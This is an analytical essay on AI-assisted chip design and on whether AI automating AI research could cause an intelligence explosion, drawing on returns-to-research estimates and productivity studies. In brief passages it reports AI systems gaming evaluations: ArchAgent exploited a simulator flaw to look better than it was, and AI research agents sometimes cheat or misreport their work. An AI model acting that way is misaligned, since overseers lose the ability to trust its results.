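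Google later used 10 AlphaChip layouts in its TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. It used seven more in Axion, a general-purpose processor, and the Taiwanese company MediaTek adapted the method for its own chips. In the v5e, AlphaChip's wires were 3.2 percent shorter than those in human experts' layouts, according to The Decoder. But people still did most of the design work at both companies, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google unveils AlphaChip AI-assisted chip design technology*.

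### Can anyone reproduce the results?

Google released code in 2022 but kept its TPU blocks secret, so outsiders could not repeat the original experiment. A second team at Google had argued that well-tuned simulated annealing gave better layouts. Google declined to publish that team's paper after an internal committee decided the data did not support the paper's conclusions. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues tested the released code on public designs and also found that annealing generally did better.

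*Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024) combined these two studies into a broad attack on the *Nature* paper. Markov objected that the six-hour figure excluded practice time, that the results covered only five blocks, and that nobody could tell how hard the human experts had tried. He also repeated allegations of scientific misconduct, which the Google researchers deny. *Nature* investigated, let the paper stand and published an addendum in September 2024.

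Goldie and colleagues replied that Markov had co-written one of the two studies and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, without disclosing either. They also argued that Cheng and colleagues had not tested the real method, because they had given the network no practice on other chips, used far less computing power, trained it too little and tested it on designs for old manufacturing processes.

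Cheng and colleagues then ran new tests to meet these objections. They used the practised network that Google had released in 2024, about ten times as many programs to gather experience, longer training and additional designs for a 7-nanometre process. They compared the methods on three designs, each in three manufacturing processes:

- Annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases, though AlphaChip did better on one measure of timing in most of them.
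- A commercial tool from Cadence had the shortest wires of all in eight cases.
- Human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of the six cases with larger designs.
- On one design, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, annealing about 900 and the commercial tool fewer than three.

Cheng and colleagues also found that AlphaChip's cost formula poorly predicted the quality of the finished chip. The rank correlation between the cost and the final wire length was 0.40, and between the cost and the worst timing error it was only 0.05, where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

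This answers most of Google's objections, but the designs were still not TPU blocks, and AlphaChip may do better on blocks like those it was trained on. Goldie and colleagues report that in a blind test inside Google in 2020, AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 blocks to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with a few ties. So Google's engineers may have had good reasons to use it, but outsiders have less reason to believe it generally beats older methods, especially since Google did not provide benchmark results when Communications of the ACM asked for them.

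The dispute is bitter, but its outcome matters little for the pace of chip progress. Even if all of Google's claims are correct, making the wires in ten blocks 3.2 percent shorter improves a chip only slightly.

### Can AI invent better circuits?

AlphaChip arranges circuits that people have designed, but newer systems change the circuits themselves. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to repeatedly rewrite a program. An automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for the next round. In 2025, the company reported that AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU.

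Researchers at Berkeley and Google built ArchAgent, a system that uses AlphaEvolve to improve caches (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, *ArchAgent*, 2026). A cache is a small, fast memory that holds data the processor may need again soon. When it is full, a replacement policy determines which data to remove. ArchAgent writes new policies as code and tests them in a simulated processor.

In two days, ArchAgent found a policy that ran recordings of Google's own workloads 8.2 percent faster than a simple standard policy. The best earlier policy had gained 2.9 percent. On SPEC 2006, a set of test programs that researchers have studied for years, ArchAgent took 18 days to gain 0.9 percent. Gupta and colleagues asked the creators of earlier policies how long their work had taken, and concluded that ArchAgent had worked three to five times as fast.

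The large, quick gain came where people had done less tuning. Google's workloads ran 9.5 percent slower under the most advanced policy for SPEC than under the simple standard one, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Where experts had competed for years, ArchAgent's gain was about the size of a typical human one. Gupta and colleagues tested the policies on longer runs of the same workloads that ArchAgent had used in its search, so the gains might be smaller on other programs.

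Testing took much of the time. One full simulation could last more than 12 hours, and some simulations of several cores took two to four days, so ArchAgent had to search with shortened runs. It also found a flaw in the simulator. The simulator lost data that ArchAgent's policy did not store, which saved the simulated processor the work of writing it to main memory. The policy appeared to beat the best human-designed one by 3 to 4 percent, but it would not have worked in a real chip.

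In *ArchAgent v2*, Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues (2026) moved on to prefetchers, which load data before the processor requests it. In two months, their system beat the human winner of a 2026 competition by 0.3 percent. They profiled more than 12,000 of the system's candidate designs.

These results suggest that AI can make this kind of research much cheaper. But the better chips exist only in simulation, and neither project measured whether a product could reach the market sooner.

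### From a written description to a layout

Other agents try to take a whole design from description to layout. *NL2GDS* (2026) connects a language model to open-source design tools to do this. The start-up Verkor gave its agent a 219-word specification for a processor, and the agent produced a complete layout in 12 hours. Kundu, in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*, says the processor performs about as well as a cheap Intel processor from 2011. Verkor had tested the design only in simulation.

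Agents have also started working on analog circuits, which handle continuous signals and have long been hard to automate. In the experiments reported in *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026), general-purpose coding agents write programs that generate a layout, check the result and revise it, tens to hundreds of times. Each round takes a few minutes to tens of minutes. People set the requirements and comment at a few milestones.

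AI agents still benefit from older design software. *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (Ding, Sun et al., 2026) compared two ways of using agents on 11 tasks. In one, agents wrote the detailed hardware description directly. In the other, they wrote in a more abstract language, used existing software to translate it, and then refined the translation. The second method's circuits were 2.6 times as fast on average. Human designers made a similar change when synthesis software let them stop drawing gates.

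Complex designs remain difficult. A survey from July 2026, *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design*, still found that hardware descriptions written directly by language models were often functionally wrong. Zalcberg, in *AI tools*, a chip designer's comparison with software, offers four reasons why AI has made slower progress in chips:

- Companies keep their designs secret, so models have little to learn from. GitHub has 518 million code repositories, but fewer than 7,000 carry tags for the two main hardware languages.
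- A programmer can test code in seconds, while a chip simulation may run overnight.
- A company can fix software after release, but not a finished chip.
- The design tools are mostly proprietary, so models have seen few examples of how to use them.

The second and third reasons are also why verification was already such a large part of chip design.

### Agents that improve the design software

An agent could have a more lasting effect by improving the tools that every later project uses. *Progress and Roadmap Toward an Automated EDA R&D Engineer* (Ghose, Kahng and Pramanik, 2026) distinguishes agents that run design tools, agents that rewrite the tools' code and agents that produce parts of a design. It describes three working examples.

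Like AlphaChip, the first places macros, but it uses a language model that can interpret images and follows written rules of good layout. On two designs, its total timing error was 30 and 57 percent lower than that of human experts, though its wires were longer than those from two commercial tools. Two designs are not much evidence, because timing varies from run to run. When Cheng and colleagues ran AlphaChip nine times on one design, the total timing error varied sixfold.

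The other two examples rewrite OpenROAD, an open-source layout program. One evolves its placement methods, and the other changes code across the whole program. Both produced versions that gave better layouts on several designs. If this continues, layout software could improve much faster than it did between 2010 and 2015.

But no agent yet does an EDA researcher's whole job, which includes reading about a new idea, building it into the software and deciding whether it helped. Ghose and colleagues think the models' abilities are now less of an obstacle than the systems around them. Agents still need reliable tests that take less computation, scores that put hard requirements first, and better ways to verify code changes. They also need memory that lasts for months, a way to coordinate with each other, and tools whose internal state they can read.

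### What companies claim

The table gives the companies' own figures. Tom's Hardware reported those for Synopsys in *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* and those for the start-up Cognichip in *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*. OpenAI published most of its figures in November 2026. Jalapeño is OpenAI's first chip for running AI models, and Redwood is an AI chip from the start-up Architect Labs.

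| Tool and chip | Better chip | Cheaper design | Shorter cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synopsys DSO.ai, customers' chips | Up to 25% less power | Productivity more than tripled | – |
| OpenAI's models, Jalapeño | Gates take up 13% less area in one unit and 10% less in another | A smaller team | 9 months from first logic description to factory, instead of 18 to 24 |
| OpenAI's models, AMD's next top graphics processor | Up to 14% better power, performance and area | – | "A year of progress" in under 5 months |
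| Architect Labs, Redwood | 3.4 times the performance per watt of an Nvidia board (projected) | Two people wrote the specification, and AI did the logic design | Under 2 weeks to a prototype |
| Cognichip, customers' chips | – | – | Days instead of months |

The weakest claim about Redwood is that it is a better chip. It exists only on a reprogrammable chip, where it produced 12.1 tokens (pieces of text) per second, compared with 28 for the Nvidia board. The Russian news report *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026) explains that the factor of 3.4 is a forecast for a version that nobody has manufactured. Architect Labs also ran a small language model on Redwood and had it look for ways to speed up its own calculations, which the company called an early form of recursive self-improvement. The model found some improvements, but this task was much narrower than designing its own successor.

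Jalapeño is better evidence because OpenAI has working chips, but the figures are not entirely consistent. OpenAI now reports a saving of 13 percent for what seems to be the same unit for which it earlier reported 8 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*. People also designed the overall architecture.

The AMD result may be the most impressive, since engineers had already optimised those circuits heavily. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it sent to the factory. A year of progress in five months would be at least 2.4 times the usual pace. But this was a single burst, and the models may have found savings that people had overlooked for years. OpenAI also doesn't explain how it combined power, performance and area into one percentage.

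The tools are improving quickly. OpenAI asked several of its models to make two small open-source processors faster, and gave each model the same limit on how much text it could produce. Its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest average score on both. All the models scored better when they designed a processor from written requirements than when they improved an existing one, perhaps because they could leave out features that the test did not reward.

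### Do new chips arrive faster?

None of these tools makes transistors smaller, but they can fit the same function into less space. If all the logic on a chip shrank by 13 percent, about 15 percent more logic would fit into the same area. At the pace of Moore's law, that gain takes about five months. To raise the growth rate permanently, the tools would have to keep producing similar savings.

The dates of Google's TPUs are a small test of whether AI has shortened the design cycle. Goldie and colleagues report that Google sent the v5e layouts to the factory in August 2020, the v5p layouts in September 2021 and the Trillium layouts in October 2022. AlphaChip placed more blocks each time (10, then 15, then 25), but the interval between layouts stayed at 13 months. This is only weak evidence against a speedup, because there are just three dates and Google may have used any time it saved to design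 more ambitious chips.

Designing a chip for an advanced process still takes the industry 12 to 24 months, according to *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026). Jalapeño's nine months would be a clear improvement. In Tom's Hardware's *'This is how AI should be used'*, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, credits a very talented team as well as AI. The team also avoided difficult new technologies such as stacking chips. A revised version reportedly delivered up to 25 percent more performance per watt, so the first may have needed a good deal of improvement. OpenAI expected only small deployments in late 2026 and a wider rollout in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*.

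A company can also release chips more often without designing any of them faster. Two teams that each need two years per chip can together finish one every year. OpenAI's projects already overlap, with its second chip almost ready for manufacturing and a third in development. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that the industry's research spending grows by 7 percent a year and the number of chip designers by 3 to 5 percent. Cloud companies' own AI chips have added $15 billion to $20 billion of design work that barely existed five years ago. Any estimate of how much AI has sped up chip releases would first have to subtract the effect of this spending.

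When the *Nature* paper appeared in 2021, a participant in an online forum guessed that such methods would increase the amount of AI training a dollar could buy by about 10 percent, not 100. The participant expected another 5 percent the next year, 2.5 percent the year after, and so on, for an eventual total of about 21 percent. A chip engineer replied that even 1 percent was too optimistic for performance, but that better layout tools could free engineers from waiting up to a week for results. The engineer expected companies to use the saved time for more design work, because they were used to a cycle of one to two years.

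The forecast looks about right on the size of the gains, although nobody has measured the increase in training per dollar. It looks less accurate on timing. Gains from layout may well have shrunk as the forecaster expected, but people then began using AI to design the logic itself, and OpenAI's largest reported gain came five years later.

The forecaster also suspected that production was a bigger bottleneck than design, and Ho's plans for OpenAI's next chips give this some support. Ho doubts that the company will complete several nine-month projects in a row, because the technology each new chip needs will not be ready in time. He also sees no point in replacing a whole fleet of chips with ones only 2 percent better.

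## How far does the comparison carry over to AI research?

In AI research, as in chip design, each advance takes more effort than the last, and by current estimates the difficulty rises faster in AI software than it did in chips. But AI systems could eventually take over all the researchers' tasks, whereas design software took over only some of the engineers' tasks. A company can also install better AI software on machines it already owns. Whether these two differences would be enough for explosive growth depends largely on how much computing power AI researchers need for their experiments, because they can't create computing power just by thinking.

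### Comparing the two loops

| Feature | Computers that help design chips | AI systems that help with AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Work the machines do | Particular tasks, such as layout and simulation | Most of the coding at leading companies, and a growing share of whole projects |
| Role of people | Essential throughout | Still essential in 2026, but companies aim to automate their work |
| Time before an improvement helps produce the next one | Months to years | Almost none for some changes, about three months for a newly trained model |
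| Physical steps | Making masks and chips, developing processes, building factories | Running experiments and training on existing chips |
| Extra effort each doubling takes, compared with the last | About 14 percent | About 44 to 78 percent |

Chan and colleagues mention chip design tools as an earlier feedback loop. They think AI may differ in how much it contributes to building its next generation. At Anthropic, AI systems wrote a few percent of the approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. But the share of code AI writes is weak evidence of the share of research it does. Software has chosen and placed most of the gates on new chips for decades, and engineers still spend a year or more on each design.

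A better measure is the share of the research that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision. By Anthropic's count, this share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. People still have to step in when the systems cheat, misreport their work or get stuck.

If AI systems could fully replace researchers, companies could run a great many of them. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that took up to eight hours. That works out to 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands of people leading AI companies employ. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, and assume that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

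That assumption may be too generous. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), point out that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's. Ten million of them would then do the work of only a few thousand people. But this inefficiency would matter less over time, because part of the systems' job is to make AI more efficient.

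*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways better AI can help research. Efficiency gains let a company do more AI research with the same computing power, and capability gains reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. Faster chips gave engineers mainly the first kind of help. Engineers could run the same simulation sooner, but someone still had to write a new program before computers could take over another task. A more capable AI system may take over new tasks without anyone writing a program for each one. This matters because any essential task left to people remains a weak link.

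The returns ratio is lower for AI software than for chips. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated it in three fields of AI research, and Chan and colleagues report central values between 1.2 and 1.9, compared with about 5 for chips. The figures are not fully comparable, since the one for chips counts spending on equipment as well as people. Still, the case for explosive growth has to rest on a workforce that grows with every improvement, not on AI being an easier subject for research.

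### Copying software and manufacturing chips

An AI model consists of a very large file of numbers and the programs that run it. When engineers improve either, they can copy the new version onto every machine in a data centre. If a change halves the computing each AI researcher needs, the company can run twice as many researchers on the same machines almost immediately.

A better chip design does not improve the machines already in the data centre. The factory has to make each new chip separately, and the company has to install it.

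Some software improvements also involve waiting. Training a new model can take three months or more, about as long as a wafer spends in the factory. But companies have more control over this delay. Suppose a training run takes two months and researchers make training 30 times as efficient. Eth and Davidson suggest that a company could use a factor of three to shorten the run to about three weeks, and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful model. Researchers can also improve a model after its main training or give it better tools, both of which take much less time.

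If companies instead used every gain to train larger models, training runs would still take as long as they do now. Progress could still be very fast, but it could not become hyperbolic if every improvement required another full run.

### The argument from Moore's law against explosive growth

The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten wrote in a January 2018 post for CITP, the university's technology policy centre, that Moore's law was "the best historical analogy" for rapid growth in machine intelligence. He estimated that computing power had improved about ten-billion-fold without fundamentally changing human life. He argued that people had to find ways to turn computing into things they valued, such as better health, and that each further doubling helped less.

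Felten's main example was chess. Computers and chess algorithms had both improved exponentially for more than 30 years, but the programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, had risen in a straight line. If a machine's ability to design machines also rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence grows roughly as T log T, where T is time, which is barely faster than a straight line. Felten found it plausible that machine design works like chess, though he did not claim to know this, and he objected to Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

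The objection to Good is fair, but the chess example depends on the scale. A player with a 100-point advantage should win 64 percent of games, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8, so steady growth in Elo points is exponential growth in the odds of winning. The same progress can look steady or explosive depending on the measure, as it can when we count transistors or percentages. Chess ratings don't measure how much more research a better system gets done, which is what we need to know for the feedback loop.

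Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, bases his case more directly on research productivity. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first. The number of new drugs approved in the US per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He also cites the 18-fold fall in chip research productivity. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same pattern, because the difficulty lies in the problems, whoever works on them. Even a slow decline would become large over many rounds of self-improvement.

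This is right about the problems, but the number of researchers also grows over many rounds. Suppose software researchers double their output each time the technology doubles. After ten doublings, they do about 1,000 times as much work. With the returns ratio for chips, the next doubling takes about four times as much effort as the first, and with a ratio of 1.2 it takes about 320 times as much. In both cases, the researchers' output grows faster than the effort required. With a ratio of 0.7, the next doubling takes about 20,000 times as much effort as the first, and progress slows as Thorstad expects. So a fall in research productivity rules out an explosion only if it is steep enough.

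Thorstad also criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 used Moore's law to argue for hyperbolic growth. Bostrom supposed that AI had doubled in ability every 18 months under roughly constant research effort. Once the AI system itself supplied the effort, its ability would reach infinity after 18 months. The effort behind Moore's law was far from constant, so the premise is wrong. In Bostrom's model, the speed of improvement is proportional to the square of the system's ability. Correcting the premise with the figures for chips lowers the exponent from 2 to about 1.8, which still gives hyperbolic growth.

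Another of Thorstad's objections is harder to answer. Transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. If better technology raises researchers' output less than proportionally, growth accelerates only when the feedback strength exceeds one divided by the returns ratio. This threshold is about 0.2 for chips, but between 0.53 and 0.83 for AI software.

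An improvement that only lets a company run more copies of an AI researcher should have a strength close to 1. Nobody knows the strength for improvements that make each AI researcher more capable. Chan and colleagues assume it is also 1, but call the assumption potentially questionable. It could be higher, since a thousand mediocre researchers may be unable to do what one brilliant researcher can.

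Bottlenecks or natural limits could also end an acceleration soon after it starts. Cunningham and colleagues call such a brief acceleration a "growth spurt". For example, if the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, better code can at most double the speed. AI will probably help most where researchers can check results with little effort. Intel ran into similar bottlenecks as it automated chip design.

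Finally, improvements may become harder to find as AI advances, even if returns are good enough now. Software can improve only so far on fixed hardware, so the returns ratio must eventually fall below 1. How soon depends on how much room for improvement is left. Forethought guesses that training the first AI system as capable as top human experts will take about 100,000 times as much computation as a person uses to learn. Software improvements might close that gap and then bring a further ten-million-fold gain, or a trillion-fold in all. The human brain is some evidence that closing the gap is possible, but the further gain is much more speculative.

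### How quickly do returns to AI software diminish?

Eth and Davidson illustrate the question with an imaginary AI researcher who writes one paper a month. After two papers, software efficiency doubles, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

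If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes a month and a half, each later one takes 75 percent as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity after eight months. The dividing line is a returns ratio of 1, as it is for chips.

Eth and Davidson estimated the real ratio by comparing how fast algorithms had improved with how fast research on them had grown. Most of their figures come from the research group Epoch, which measured research effort by the number of researchers in a field.

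| Field | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research effort |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (probably between 0.8 and 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, by amount of training data needed | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last estimate is the crudest. The median type of algorithm improved by 28 percent a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 4, but most programmers don't do research on algorithms.

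Eth and Davidson then adjusted for progress that these figures leave out. Counting advances outside training, such as ways to make models think faster, might double the ratio, and counting new capabilities might double it again. Their best guess was therefore between 1 and 4. But computing power had grown throughout the period, and some of the apparent progress in software may have depended on that growth. They lowered their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which hardware stayed fixed.

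This range spans the threshold, and its ends depend more on judgement than on data. It is better evidence that an explosion is possible than that it is likely. Forethought also reports Davidson and Tom Houlden's estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

Even a ratio below 1 could allow a burst of rapid progress. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month once AI systems have taken over all the research. With a ratio of 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in less than a year. With a ratio of 3, the second doubling takes 19 days and the fifth takes fewer than five.

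Chan and colleagues calculate what Ho and Whitfill's newer estimates would imply. Averaging the central values for the three fields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half.

A λ of 1.40 is odd, however, because it means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, when we would expect some of them to duplicate each other's work. With the same returns ratio and a λ of 1, progress would take about 23 months to become ten times as fast. That delay is modest compared with the uncertainty about the ratio, whose 90 percent intervals include values below 1 for two of the three fields.

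Chan and colleagues list several reasons the ratio could be wrong. The estimates measure how efficiently researchers can train models, but the size of an automated workforce depends on how efficiently a company can run them. Ho and Whitfill counted people who had published papers, and the result depends on which neighbouring fields they included. Growth in computing power probably made the returns to research look too high, and leaving out improvements made after the main training probably made them look too low.

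### Linked research and three feedback loops

Software can also improve faster with help from other fields, which is why Davidson and colleagues link several research sectors in their model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that making either AI software or chips 1 percent better raises that technology's own yearly improvement by 0.8 percent and the other's by 0.3 percent. Alone, neither technology's growth rate would rise, because its yearly improvement would increase by a smaller percentage than the technology itself. But when both are 1 percent better, each one's yearly improvement increases by 1.1 percent, so both growth rates rise.

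One weak link can prevent this. In the example, the combined strength is 0.8 plus the square root of the product of the two links between the fields. If one link is 0.01 instead of 0.3, the combined strength is only about 0.85. The old loop between computers and chip progress probably had a link this weak.

In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Simulated growth reaches infinity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. But Chan and colleagues point out that we lack data on which tasks will stay difficult and how much they would slow down the rest.

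The feedback through money in this model requires AI to be useful outside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case where it isn't, because AI systems become excellent at optimising algorithms without improving as much at most other work. Progress in software efficiency would then accelerate, but the wider economy would hardly change.

Forethought divides the ways AI could improve itself into three loops. In the first, AI improves software. In the second, it does the research behind better chips, and in the third, AI and robots build and run the factories. The percentages in the table are rough judgements of how likely progress would be to accelerate once machines did all the work.

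| Loop | People whose work machines do | Main delay | Chance of acceleration, this loop alone | Chance together with the loops above | Possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI researchers | Training models, about three months | 50% | 50% | Trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Researchers at companies such as Nvidia and TSMC | Adapting factories and making chips, many months | 65% | 75% | Million-fold |
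| Chip production | Everyone who builds and runs chip factories | Building factories, years | 80% | 90% | 100,000-fold |

The loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest. Software has the shortest delays and the least certain returns.

Forethought expects AI to take over software research first. AI companies can collect data on their own work, and a program can often check quickly whether a software change helped. Chip research involves more varied tasks, and much of the knowledge passes from experienced engineers to their apprentices. Hardware experiments also have to be done physically. The record of Moore's law is therefore most relevant to the second and third loops. If the software loop fails to produce an explosion, the other two still could, but it would begin much more gradually.

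### Do AI researchers need more computing power?

The strongest reason to doubt an explosion through software alone is that researchers need computers for their experiments. The usual way to test a new training method is to train a model with it. If a million AI researchers share the machines that a thousand people used before, each has a thousandth as much computing power for experiments. Running the AI researchers also takes up some of those machines.

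Experiments already use most of the available computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of its models. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. They also cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. Most of the remaining cost was presumably computing, whereas Intel spent only a few percent of its research budget on computing for chip design. A shortage of computing would therefore hurt AI companies far more than it would have hurt Intel.

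How much a fixed amount of computing would limit research depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between computing and researchers' work. With salaries at a third of costs, the weak-link formula that Jones and Tonetti use implies that even unlimited researchers could make research at most 1.19 times as fast if σ were 0.3, 1.5 times as fast if it were 0.5, and about five times as fast if it were 0.8. If σ were 1 or more, there would be no upper limit.

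Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. If computing becomes cheaper relative to researchers, and companies then buy much more of it per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu fitted two models to the same data and got opposite results. In the first, computing and researchers' work were substitutes, so more researchers could make up for a lack of computing. In the second, which accounted for the growing size of the most advanced AI systems, the two were complements, with σ below 1.

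Suppose, for example, that computing becomes half as expensive relative to researchers, and companies buy four times as much of it per researcher. This implies a σ of 2. But if training a leading model also comes to require eight times as much computing, a full-scale experiment costs four times as much relative to a researcher, and companies can run only half as many per researcher. Measured in full-scale experiments, σ is 0.5.

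The main question is whether useful experiments have to grow along with the leading models. If they don't, better software eases the shortage of computing power, because each experiment needs less of it. Eth and Davidson imagine researchers training a model the size of GPT-3, a large model from 2020, on a laptop. But if experiments must be about as large as the best model a company can train, efficiency doesn't help much. The company will use the efficiency gains to train a more powerful model, and the next experiment will need just as many machines.

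There is evidence on both sides. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also find mistakes before running an experiment, stop unpromising experiments early and analyse each result more thoroughly. They might concentrate on improvements that need little computing power, such as better instructions and tools for existing models.

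However, researchers can see the value of some ideas only in large models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing but relatively small ones otherwise. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that training efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Researchers limited to small experiments might have missed much of that progress. Cunningham and colleagues, like Chan and colleagues, consider the evidence on computing unresolved.

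How much a huge workforce could add depends on more than computing. In Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Philip Trammell argues that more researchers help only to the extent that they can divide the work into useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. The standard growth models assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Going from 2,000 researchers to 20 million is about 13 doublings, while research effort in chips doubled only about four times between 1971 and 2014. Trammell considers it implausible to extend the models that far, though he still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion.

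## Has AI progress sped up as AI took over more of the research?

AI progress has probably sped up since late 2025, at least on programming, mathematics and other tasks whose answers a computer can check. At Anthropic, the pace roughly doubled within a year. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, attributes most of that change to AI's help with the research, while other analysts attribute more of it to computing power. As late as October 2026, Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up, although AI was writing most of its production code.

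Chip designers' output rose sharply, but Moore's law did not keep getting faster. The same could happen in AI, so we need to measure both each worker's output and how fast models improve.

### How much more does each worker get done?

The most reliable way to measure a tool's effect is to decide at random when people may use it. METR (2026) had experienced open-source programmers list tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Between February and June 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval: 2 to 39 percent).

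METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers who worked on more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to help. Ten programmers from the first trial needed 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 newcomers needed 4 percent less. But both confidence intervals included zero, and the one for the returning programmers ran from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more.

The true savings were probably larger, because the people and tasks that AI helped most tended to drop out. A growing number of programmers did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR was now paying them $50 an hour instead of $150. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Others ran several AI agents at once and had trouble saying how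 long each task took. METR concluded that the trial gave only very weak evidence about the size of the gain, and began to redesign the trial.

Companies' figures on AI-written code are more recent but harder to interpret. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*, AI's share of new code at Google rose from 25 percent in October 2024 to 50 percent a year later and then to 75 percent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a similar share. An 80 percent share could mean that people write as much code as before and AI adds four lines for each of theirs, making five times as much code in total, or that the total is unchanged and people spend the time they save checking the AI's code.

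Epoch AI tried to measure the amount of work instead, using the public code of OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. People sometimes contributed more than 24 hours' worth of work in a day by this measure, and the share of days on which they did so was small but growing. These are estimates by AI models, though, and engineers working without AI might have chosen smaller changes.

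OpenAI's *Research acceleration* covers research tasks as well as code. Between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents thus did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. Their success rate ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

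Researchers' own estimates of AI's help can be much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

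OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's staff. If a team would do as well with agents and 60 percent of its people as with all its people and no agents, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is far below 12, although the two companies' staff use different models and answered different questions.

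### From faster coding to faster research

A programmer who writes code ten times as fast does not do research ten times as fast, because research also involves choosing experiments and interpreting results. METR (2026) converts one into the other with this formula:

**gain in research output = (β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1))**

Here β is the share of their time researchers spent on coding before AI, and *g* is how many times faster coding has become. As in the weak-link models, σ is the elasticity of substitution, here between code and the other work. The formula assumes that researchers divide their time optimally between the two.

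Suppose a researcher spends half their time coding, and AI then makes coding ten times as fast. If σ is close to zero, the researcher gets 1.8 times as much research done. That rises to 2.3 times if σ is one half and 3.2 times as σ approaches 1. METR does not know the right value for AI research, so it tests a range.

The gain shrinks again when researchers have to share computers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

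**software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing for experiments^0.45**

If labour becomes 2.3 times as productive and computing stays the same, progress is only about 1.6 times as fast. A tenfold gain in coding could therefore speed up progress only modestly, even if research problems get no harder.

METR has also compared AI agents with people on a real research problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people had sped up training 33-fold in 82 steps since May 2024. METR estimated that each further one percent speedup took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, mostly on ideas that failed.

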